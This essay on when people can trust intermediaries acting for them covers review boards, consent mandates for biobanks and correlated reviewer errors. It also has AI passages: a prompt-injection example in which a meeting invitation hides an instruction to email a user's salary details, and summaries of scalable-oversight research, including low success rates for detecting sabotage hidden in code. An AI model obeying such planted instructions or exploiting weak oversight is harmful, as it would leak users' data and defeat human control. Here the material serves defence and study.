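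A nurse's kindness is evidence about the nurse, but it is little evidence about a trial that someone else designed. Inferring that the trial is trustworthy because the nurse is kind can be badly wrong, as the Tuskegee syphilis study shows. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 Black men in Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The men believed they were being treated for "bad blood". Researchers withheld effective treatment from them even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

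Eunice Rivers, a Black public health nurse, was the men's main contact with the study for more than thirty years. She drove them to their examinations, visited them at home and helped persuade families to allow autopsies in return for burial money. Many of the men were fond of her, and by most accounts she cared about them. Historians still disagree about how much to blame her. A Black nurse in segregated Alabama had little power to overrule white government doctors, and she had been trained to follow doctors' orders.

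The men had some grounds for trusting Rivers as a person, but she was not judging the study for them and had no power to change it. The people who had that power gained from the men's cooperation. If the men had known what the doctors were doing and why, they would have stopped trusting them.

The government did eventually ask for a review. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service, had complained that the study was immoral, and in February 1969 the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) convened a panel of doctors and health officials, none of them Black. All but one favoured leaving the men untreated and continuing the study. The exception, a professor of medicine named Gene Stollerman, argued that the men should be treated. The panel also advised the agency to seek the support of local doctors, and the county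 medical society, by then largely Black, agreed to cooperate. The study stopped only in 1972, after Buxtun had given the story to the press.

The agency that ran the study picked the panel's reviewers, and nobody spoke for the men. The panel still looked like a respectable intermediary, because its members had excellent credentials and considered medical questions such as whether penicillin might harm men who had been ill for so long. The local doctors' cooperation then added another approval, but the men had not asked those doctors to speak for them either. The men could not have checked any of this, because nobody told them that there was a panel.

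### Review boards and the companies that pay them

The Tuskegee panel depended on the agency for its appointment, and commercial review boards today depend for their income on the fees they charge trial sponsors, usually drug or device makers. According to Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, which draws on GAO's 2023 report, these boards reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in the United States in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies, Advarra and WCG, account for nearly all the drug trials that for-profit boards review. Private equity firms have invested in the industry, and GAO warned that an emphasis on speed and profit might make such boards less attentive to harm.

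Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that wants stricter federal oversight, offers no evidence that commercial boards approve worse studies, and there are reasons to expect some of them to do well. They review trials all day, while the members of a hospital's own board are often volunteers with other jobs. Hospitals also have their own interest in trials, which bring them money and prestige. Two of the three independent boards that GAO tested refused to be hurried.

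Even so, a patient has less reason to trust a board that the sponsor pays. She cannot see how good its reviews are, so its interests are among the few things she can judge it by. If the board earns the same fee whatever it decides, it loses no money directly by refusing one trial. But the sponsor can send its next twenty trials elsewhere, and both sides know this. With only two large firms, the sponsor has fewer alternatives, which might make a firm more willing to refuse, but it might also make each large client more valuable to the firm.

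It would be better if the sponsor paid into a common fund and somebody else assigned the trial to a board, much as a court assigns a judge. Short of that, a sponsor refused by one board should have to tell the next. The Food and Drug Administration considered requiring this in 2002 and dropped the idea in 2006. Without such a rule, a sponsor can keep applying until a board approves the trial, and the patient will see only that approval.

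### Replacing a whole committee

Payment by industry was also the stated issue in a prominent recent dispute about an American expert panel. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. Doctors and parents follow its recommendations, which also affect what insurers have to cover. On June 9, 2025, Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members.

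Kennedy said that the committee had a long history of conflicts of interest, had become little more than a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that he had to replace all its members to win back public trust. His department added that, without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. The dismissed members replied in the medical journal *JAMA* that the purge had stripped the programme of its expertise and institutional knowledge. They and many medical societies saw it as a way for a long-standing critic of vaccines to get the advice he wanted. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues later reported, also in *JAMA*, that members' declared conflicts had fallen sharply since 2000.

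Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticized vaccines or the official response to Covid. One withdrew before the first meeting. In late June 2025 the new committee recommended against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, though earlier reviews had found no evidence that it caused harm. In December it voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every newborn, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative. Supporters said these babies were at very low risk, while critics said tests miss some infected mothers and babies can catch the virus from other people. In January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for all children without a committee vote. By then the American Academy of Pediatrics had published its own schedule and joined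 a lawsuit against the department, and groups of states had begun to issue their own advice.

Kennedy was right that financial ties can damage a committee's claim to trust. But a conflict of interest concerns a particular member and a particular vote. The usual remedy is to make the member declare it, bar him from voting on that product and, if it is serious, remove him. Evidence that some members have conflicts is a weak reason to dismiss them all. The department's remark about 2028 is also revealing, because committee terms overlap so that no one administration can quickly choose most of the members. Whatever their merits, the new members knew that the official they advised could replace the whole committee at once.

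A parent who had relied on the committee for years, and heard in December 2025 that it had changed its advice on hepatitis B, could not tell from its name alone whether the evidence had changed or only the committee's members. None of this shows that a particular vote was wrong, which depends on the evidence about that vaccine. She also faced rival experts, the situation Goldman wrote about. Counting the experts on each side would help her only if the paediatricians and the state panels had looked at the evidence for themselves, and their published reasons are the best place to check.

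### Checks on independence

People who set up an intermediary can therefore give the principal better grounds for trust by making its independence visible. A lay person, or a journalist on her behalf, can verify every arrangement in the table without understanding the science.

| Matter | What to arrange | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Several bodies nominate members, including people who represent those at risk | Whoever wants the answer to be yes picks the members |
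| Payment | The fee is the same whatever the verdict, and the payer does not choose the reviewer | The payer can move its business after a refusal |
| Removal | Fixed, overlapping terms, and removal one member at a time for a stated cause | One official can dismiss everyone without showing what each did wrong |
| Published reasons | A short statement of what the committee decided, why, and the best argument against it | Only the verdict is public |
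| Dissent | Members can publish a disagreement under their own names or anonymously | Every recorded vote is unanimous |

Some of these arrangements conflict. Strong protection from removal would protect bad committees as well as good ones, and a committee that nobody can remove may stop listening to the people it serves. Allowing removal only for cause is a reasonable compromise if someone other than the appointing official decides whether there is cause. Letting patients' groups nominate members helps only if the groups are independent, and drug companies fund many of them. Choosing some members by lot is another way to keep people with a stake in the committee's decisions from controlling appointments.

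Publishing dissent is probably the easiest of these safeguards. If the agency had been required to publish Stollerman's objection in 1969, someone outside the government would have learned that a respected physician wanted the men treated, three years before the press reported the study. Published dissent also lets a novice see whether the majority answered the objection, which a single verdict hides. A long run of unanimous votes proves nothing by itself, since a committee may send bad protocols back for revision before it votes, but it is still worth asking a member when she last disagreed.

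If a committee publishes its reasons, members may speak less frankly, and sponsors will object to revealing their plans to competitors. Some of these objections are fair, and a committee can leave out a chemical formula while still describing the risks. Harvey and Laurie also distinguish transparency, which only makes information available, from openness, which lets outsiders use and assess it. Posting four hundred pages of minutes on a website would be transparent, and adding a one-page summary in plain language would make the committee open.

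Many principals would not read even the one page, just as the Copenhagen parents did not read their forms, but it would still be useful to the people they ask. Amal's doctor could tell him only that the programme existed and that the government had approved it. If the doctor had had the committee's reasons, he could also have told Amal what had worried the committee, and that the programme would not report any diseases it found.

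## Setting limits, returning to the principal and withdrawing

Amal relied on a doctor's word about one research programme as it stood at the time. Programmes change, and the people who run them find new uses for what they have collected. So even a principal with good reason to trust an intermediary needs to decide what the intermediary may do without asking her again.

Anna Mohr, a patient in Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. Her own doctor, who was there at her request, agreed with the diagnosis, and the surgeon did the work skilfully. In 1905 the state's highest court held that the surgeon had still needed her consent for the left ear. It was not an emergency, and he could have let her wake up and asked her.

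### Writing the mandate

A mandate sets out what the principal has left to the intermediary. For a collection of blood samples, it might run roughly like this:

1. The committee may approve studies of the causes and treatment of diabetes.
2. It may not approve research on mental illness or ancestry, or give samples to a company.
3. The permission lasts ten years, after which the laboratory destroys the samples unless the donor renews it.
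4. The committee must ask donors again before it adds a disease, sends samples abroad or hands the collection to another institution.
5. A donor may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The laboratory will then destroy her remaining blood and delete her record, but it cannot take her out of results it has already published.

Many members of Colombian ethics committees want something similar. Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 members of nine committees for *A blank check or a global public good?* Colombia had no national rules on broad consent, and the members disagreed about whether the international guidelines they followed allowed it. Several compared broad consent to a blank cheque or a back door. One chair wanted the consent limited to "at least a subject area, or at least a defined disease". Members said they would feel differently if research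 plans specified who oversees sample sharing, how long later users may keep the samples and how those users will destroy them.

They often could not find this out. A plan might include the city where a biobank stores the samples but not who decides what happens to them, and the researchers who submitted it often did not know the biobank's rules either. An ethics committee that approves broad consent in these circumstances lets donors delegate to a body it has not examined.

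Excluded uses are usually easier to write than the purpose. If the purpose is "diabetes" research, someone has to decide whether that includes the kidney disease that diabetes causes, and a few examples of borderline studies help more than a longer definition. An exclusion only has to name what donors are likely to object to, and the best way to find out is to ask some of them before drafting. Community representatives on the Colombian committees could help, but those interviewed said they read the consent form and not the full research plan.

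The mandate should require the intermediary to return to the principal after events that an outsider can observe, such as the sale of the collection to a company or a donor's eighteenth birthday. If it requires the committee to return "when the risks increase substantially", the committee decides whether its own conduct needs fresh permission.

A change of recipient is a good trigger for returning to the principal, because people care who receives their data. In *Willingness to participate in a personalized health cohort*, Bühler, Frahsa and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,349 adults in the pilot phase of a Swiss health study. Of these, 97% would share their data with researchers at Swiss institutions, 45% with researchers at foreign ones and 26% with the pharmaceutical industry.

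Withdrawal can mean several things, so the mandate should spell them out. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about half a million people, lets a participant stop all contact, stop both contact and the collection of more of her health records, or end all further use of her samples and data. Anonymizing samples can limit the last option. A laboratory that stores samples under a code can use the key to find a donor's blood and destroy it. If it has destroyed the key to make the samples anonymous, nobody can find hers, so a form that offers both anonymity and withdrawal should state when withdrawal will no longer be possible.

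### Blanket, broad and dynamic consent

A donor who gives blanket consent permits any future use. Under broad consent, which Sheehan defended, a governing body picks studies within an agreed range. In dynamic consent, the donor uses an online platform to follow what happens to her samples and revise her choices. She can agree to some kinds of research in advance and ask to hear about others case by case.

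| | Blanket | Broad | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intermediary may decide alone | Everything | Which studies fit the agreed range | Whatever the donor's current settings leave to it |
| Main cost | Donors give up control, and some will refuse to donate | A committee that must keep working as long as the collection exists | A platform, trained staff and the donors' time |
| Usual failure | A use the donor would have refused, and may never hear about | A range that stretches a little with each decision | Donors who stop answering or cannot use the platform |

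Among the Swiss respondents, 44% preferred general consent, which lets researchers reuse data and samples in future studies. Another 30% preferred specific consent to a single study, and 21% preferred dynamic consent. Bühler and colleagues report that support for general consent depended on people being able to withdraw at any time.

General consent was thus the most popular option, though not a majority choice. The respondents had also agreed to take part in the pilot, so they probably view research more favourably than their neighbours do. Only 43% said they understood what a biobank is, and Bühler and colleagues concede that people unfamiliar with these types of consent find them hard to tell apart. Still, the condition about withdrawal is sensible. A donor can leave over a study she dislikes only if she knows about it, so a biobank that offers general consent with a right to withdraw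 needs to give donors at least a regular list of the studies under way.

Prinsen (2024), in *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, argues that dynamic consent gives participants back the control that broad consent takes away. One advantage is that a participant can withdraw from a single project without leaving them all. Prinsen also claims, more ambitiously, that having participants approve each new project themselves reduces the need for ethics committees.

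This last claim seems wrong. Asking participants more often does not teach them to judge a study's design or its risks. Prinsen acknowledges that dynamic consent may leave people feeling responsible for complex decisions they are in no position to assess. She also warns of information fatigue, high running costs and the exclusion of people without internet access, a serious problem in South Africa, where she writes. It would be better to keep the committee to screen out bad studies and use the platform for questions that donors can answer, such as whether a company may have their samples.

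Whoever builds such a platform must also decide how to treat donors who don't reply. Suppose a biobank writes to 10,000 donors about a new study and 3,000 reply. The study loses 70% of its samples if silence counts as refusal, but if it counts as agreement, the other 7,000 donors are in practice under broad consent, even if the form calls it something else. Either rule can be fair, but donors need to know when they join which one applies.

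### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai, a small tribe whose reservation lies in the Grand Canyon, had a high rate of diabetes. In 1989, members asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University for help, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native). The tribal council authorized research on a genetic link to diabetes in May 1990, and researchers collected blood until 1994. Accounts of the number of donors range from about 230 to about 400.

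The consent form allowed the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the members understood the research to be about diabetes. The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that they gave up this work in 1991 without telling the tribe. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migrations of the tribe's ancestors. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation presentation at the university and learned how her blood had been used.

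The form's wording arguably covers schizophrenia, which is a behavioral or medical disorder. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* adds that the university's ethics board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia. But the members had agreed to what the researchers described to them, and many considered mental illness shameful. The board's approval could make a schizophrenia study reasonable to offer, but it could not widen what the members had permitted. The form's wording does not cover the migration studies, since where someone's ancestors came from is not a disorder.

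The researchers should have returned to the tribe when the diabetes work failed, because the purpose everyone had agreed on was then finished. Returning would have been easy, since the tribe was small, lived mostly in one place and had itself asked for the research. Its members also had no chance to withdraw, because for about a decade they did not know there was anything to withdraw from.

The tribe and some of its members sued. The Arizona Court of Appeals' 2008 opinion, *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation*, revived their claims, which a lower court had rejected for failing to meet the state's rules on giving notice of a claim. The parties settled in April 2010. The tribe received money and got the samples back, but no court decided what the consent had covered. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* describes how many Tribal Nations now review research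 themselves, and this raises the separate matter of consent by whole communities.

Removing the donors' names would not have solved the problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that the federal rules on research with people generally do not cover samples that researchers can no longer link to a person. But a study of anonymized Havasupai blood is still about the Havasupai. A mandate should state that its limits still apply after names are removed, because the law may not require it.

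### Repairing a missing consent

Henrietta Lacks, a Black American woman, died of cervical cancer in 1951. Doctors had taken cells from her tumour, and researchers grew them into the HeLa line, without her knowledge or consent. Laboratories around the world still use the line. In 2013 a team in Heidelberg published the genome of these cells without asking her family. Her descendants share part of her genome, so the data could reveal things about them too.

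That August the family reached an agreement with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. NIH put the full sequences under controlled access and created a six-member group, including two members of the Lacks family, to review each request. The group's co-chairs, Graham and Jorgenson, list the terms in *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (2024). Researchers may use the data only for biomedical purposes, must disclose whether the work could lead to a patent or product, must acknowledge the family in publications and may not try to contact them. Access lasts a year, according to the European Genome-phenome Archive's *HeLa Cell Genome Sequencing Studies*, and researchers must report annually on how they used the data.

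The group has used this fairly complete mandate to ask questions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Approves First Uses of HeLa Genome* (2013) reports that the group recommended approving four of the first six requests and sought more information about the other two, and that intellectual property was prominent in the discussion.

The family's power has limits, however. The group advises a committee, which advises the director of NIH, who decides. The family's two members, out of six, could not block a request even if the group made the final decision. The agreement also covers genome data but not the cells, which laboratories had been sharing for sixty years. Henrietta Lacks never gave permission, and nobody can obtain it from her now. Her descendants can only protect their own interests in the data, and hers as best they can.

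### Actions that nobody can undo

The right to withdraw protects people while an action is still under way or reversible. A biobank donor who withdraws can keep her blood out of the next study. The Havasupai got their samples back, but this did not undo the papers that researchers had already written from them.

A right to withdraw protects no one after a single irreversible act. In 2006, six healthy men in a London trial received an antibody called TGN1412, with the infusions starting about ten minutes apart. All six fell ill within an hour or two and went on to suffer organ failure, though they survived. Each had been free to leave the trial at any time, but by the time the first man felt unwell, the others had already been given the drug.

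If the researchers had treated one man and waited a day, the other five would have been spared. European regulators afterwards recommended staggering first doses in this way. The method works best for harms that are common and quick. If a drug harms a share p of the people who take it, the chance that the first k volunteers will reveal the harm is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a drug harms everyone, the first volunteer will reveal it, but if it harms 10%, there is only a 19% chance that the first two will. No practical pause between doses is long enough to reveal a harm that takes five years to appear.

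Stages also help only if someone uses the pauses between them to decide whether to continue. In the French drug trial where one volunteer died, the others in his group received another dose the morning after he was hospitalized. A staged plan should therefore name the person who can stop the study and require the researchers to tell the remaining participants about any serious harm before the study continues.

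Some acts, such as removing an appendix, cannot be tried in part first. The principal then has to agree beforehand to the particular act, and to any further irreversible step that the intermediary can foresee. Anna Mohr's surgeon could have examined both ears before the operation and asked whether he might treat whichever was worse. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example when a surgeon finds a bleeding vessel, so most legal systems let doctors act without consent in an emergency.

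An irreversible act often has a reversible alternative. Once researchers post a genome on a public website, anyone can copy it, and nobody can recall the copies. Under the HeLa arrangement, NIH can refuse to renew a researcher's access after a year, although it still relies on the researcher to delete any downloaded data. A mandate can therefore let a committee approve controlled access on its own but require it to ask donors before anyone publishes their genomes.

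### Permissions lent to software

People now give similar mandates to software agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to decide whether an agent may take a particular action for someone.

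In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent passes the job to a second agent, which is about to charge $847 to her card. A good mandate would specify the trip, the date and a ceiling, such as $1,500. Existing systems can enforce something like the ceiling, but Surapani and colleagues found no standard way for the payment service to check that the charge belongs to her task, or to cancel the authority to pay if she changes her mind halfway through. A typical permission covers a type of operation, such as reading files, without specifying its purpose, much as the Havasupai form covered "behavioral/medical disorders".

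Surapani and colleagues' checklist for organizations about to deploy an agent includes whether a person without expertise can understand what authority she is lending. She can't learn this from a box that says "Allow this action?" They would show her the operation, the data involved, the limits she set and the source that prompted the request. Suppose a calendar assistant reads an invitation containing a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. Their system blocks the email because she asked only for a summary of her meetings, then shows her what it blocked and why. She can confirm the refusal or allow the action once. She doesn't need to know anything about computer security to find a request for her salary details odd in a meeting invitation.

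Too many of these requests would train people to click yes, the same fatigue problem that dynamic consent has. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reading happen automatically and require the user's fresh approval for payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes of permission. They admit that nobody has worked out how many requests are too many. They also want fresh approval when an agent gains new tools, since a user who let it read her calendar has not agreed to let it use her bank account.

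The checklist also covers whether revoking a task stops calls already under way as well as later ones. In one proposed test, a user gives an agent an hour's access to a database and cancels after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of its credentials. A query still running when she cancels is harder to handle, and the system needs a rule for it in advance. A database can abandon a half-finished search with little harm, but a payment may already have reached the airline. The user should then get a list of what went through before she cancelled, so that she knows to ask for a refund.

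## Combining reviewers when none of them understands the whole

Anyone can see that a request for salary details doesn't belong in a meeting invitation, but a change to the software that runs a bank's payments is harder to judge. One engineer knows the database, another knows the encryption, and a lawyer knows which transfers the bank has to report, but perhaps nobody at the bank could judge the whole change alone. To review it properly, the bank must combine the judgments of people who each understand a part.

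### Dividing the work

The usual method is to break the action into claims. A committee reviewing a drug trial might proceed like this:

1. Write down what has to be true for the trial to be acceptable, such as that the dose is safe and that the clinic would notice a bad reaction in time.
2. Give each claim to someone who can check it.
3. Ask each reviewer to write down what she assumed about the rest of the trial.
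4. Have one person compare these assumptions with the plan, and ask whether the claims would be enough if they were all true.

The last two steps are easy to skip, and then nobody looks for flaws between the parts. Suppose patients absorb twice as much of the drug after a meal. The pharmacologist knows this and approves the dose, assuming that patients will fast. The nurse who checks the schedule approves it because patients can come in after breakfast. Each is right about their own part, but every patient would absorb twice the intended amount. If the pharmacologist had written "safe if the patient has fasted", someone with no medical training could have noticed the conflict with the schedule.

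NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter through this kind of mistake in 1999. One team's software reported the effect of the craft's small thrusters in pound-force seconds, but another team's software read the numbers as newton-seconds, a unit less than a quarter as large. The craft flew too close to Mars, and NASA never heard from it again.

Dividing the work also means that fewer people look at each part. Suppose three specialists each examine a third of a proposal and catch 60% of the serious flaws in their third, but a quarter of the flaws lie between the parts and are missed. Together they catch 45% of the flaws, fewer than one reviewer who understood the whole proposal and caught 60%. Relying on a long list of claims is risky too. If an action depends on 50 claims, and each has an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 60%.

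### Adding reviewers

Organizations that worry about missed flaws often have several people check the same thing. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same flaws.

Suppose 5% of the proposals that reach a committee have a serious flaw. Each of three reviewers catches 60% of these flaws, any reviewer can block a proposal, and sound proposals always pass. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Of every 1,000 proposals, the 950 sound ones pass, and so do about three of the 50 flawed ones. An approved proposal therefore has a 0.34% chance of being flawed.

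Now suppose the reviewers share a blind spot that hides a fifth of the flaws from all of them, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken textbook. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all flaws if they catch three-quarters of the visible ones. But about 21% of flaws, the hidden fifth plus a few others, will get past all three. An approved proposal then has a 1.1% chance of being flawed, more than three times as high as before.

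| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, independent | Approved proposals that are flawed | Flaws that all miss, shared blind spot | Approved proposals that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.1% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.84% | 25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.34% | 21% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 20.1% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0006% | 20.0% | 1.04% |

With the blind spot, adding reviewers cannot bring the figure below about 1.04%, because ten proposals in every 1,000 have a flaw that no reviewer can see.

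A committee that tests its members separately, by planting flaws in proposals, cannot tell whether they share a blind spot or have different ones. To find out, it has to give them all the same planted flaws and count the ones that everyone misses.

One reviewer of a different kind can help more than many similar ones. Suppose a fourth reviewer joins the three with the blind spot, and she catches none of the visible flaws but half of the invisible ones. She catches only 10% of all flaws and would do very badly if tested alone, but she cuts the chance that an approved proposal is flawed from 1.1% to 0.59%. A thousand more reviewers like the first three could not do that. She might be a former trial participant, or an engineer from another industry.

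The model leaves out the fact that reviewers also block sound proposals. If each one wrongly blocks 5% of them, independently of the others, three reviewers will block 14% and ten will block 40%. A committee can avoid this by majority vote, but then two members who miss a flaw outvote the one who saw it. With three independent reviewers, a majority vote lets through 35% of the flaws, compared with 6.4% when any one reviewer can block.

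### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to achieve independence easily by having several teams write the same critical program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. They expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately from one specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more cases.

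Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Many of the mistakes came from the same misunderstandings. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programs from different universities failed together, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. People who work separately can still make the same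 mistakes where a problem is hard for everyone.

Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The result comes from one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless.

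In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

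Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Three reviewers who share some mistakes are thus much better than one, but much worse than three independent reviewers would be.

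Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was ambiguous or especially hard. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the shared failures they found came from a defect in the specification. Whoever is right about this program, anyone who asks several people for a review can easily ask each of them beforehand which part of the question is unclear.

Rare failures are a further difficulty because nobody can observe enough of them. Aviation rules aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support such a claim with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would have to run a program for three billion hours, or over 340,000 years, without a failure. They could avoid such a long test if two programs, each failing once in 100,000 hours, failed independently, because both would then fail in the same hour only about once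 in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at this level either. A shared failure once in ten million hours would ruin the calculation and would probably never show up in a test.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Organizations now also use panels of language models as reviewers, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when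 they came from different companies.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since good models would then agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because almost every pair of models, including the weak ones, agreed more often than expected by chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes did not reliably identify which one.

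Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli turned the overlap in their mistakes into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding judges with the same φ could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

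All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. "Right" means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The test is therefore a better guide to how much the models' errors overlap than to how often they are wrong about facts.

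*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not remove their shared errors. Approval by ten AI reviewers should therefore count as about three or four independent opinions, unless someone has measured the overlap in their errors on that kind of task and found it smaller.

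### Hearing the other side

If one member of a panel usually has the right answer, a judge might find it by listening to the members argue. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

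Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people and on AI judges. Each question paired a true statement with a false one about one of ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person picked a statement before the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each in three short turns, and the person picked again. Other people instead questioned a single adviser, which might be defending the false statement. About half the participants in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic.

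| Judge and kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate corrected many of the participants, but a lone adviser did not. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, so participants had mostly recovered from their false beliefs. But with only about a hundred people in the debate condition, 58% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that weighted each person's vote by confidence did better. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right about 74% of the time, so a committee might send cases on which its members remain unsure to someone else.

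Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 gained, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was too small to rule out chance. Increasing an AI panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. Requiring three copies of the same model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Discussion among copies of the same model also tended to suppress the right answer. In panels of seven, a judge that was right against a wrong majority changed its answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a judge that was wrong against a right majority. This pattern reversed in panels of different models. The judges got their true or false beliefs from their instructions, so models that form their own views may behave differently. Still, the result is another reason to record each reviewer's verdict before the group talks, and it suggests letting the group finish without agreeing.

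Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker model decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's defense. In those pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

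In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge tended to summarize the critique without checking it. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. They also found that letting the two sides answer each other added nothing measurable, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. This is useful to a committee with little time, because asking one outsider to write the best case against a proposal is much less work than holding a debate.

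A critic must therefore know more than the judge to be useful, but a wide gap between the supervisor and the system it supervises is dangerous. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures this gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points ahead would expect to score about ten points in every eleven games. It estimates how often chains of supervision, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, succeed across a 400-point gap. The estimates are 52% for debate but only 14% for Mafia (a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies), 10% for finding sabotage hidden in code and 9% for a war game. All four fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. They are extrapolated from games, but they give little reason to expect that a method that helps a judge today will keep helping as systems improve.

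### Passing on a reason

The successful critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. Even a judge that could not have written the program could work out what it would do with that input.

Lumbroso (2026) turns this into a general principle in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. Suppose an AI coding agent finds two conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. Its supervisor can accept or reject the report. But if the agent adds that the older version still referred to a service that no longer exists, anyone who can open the file can check for that reference.

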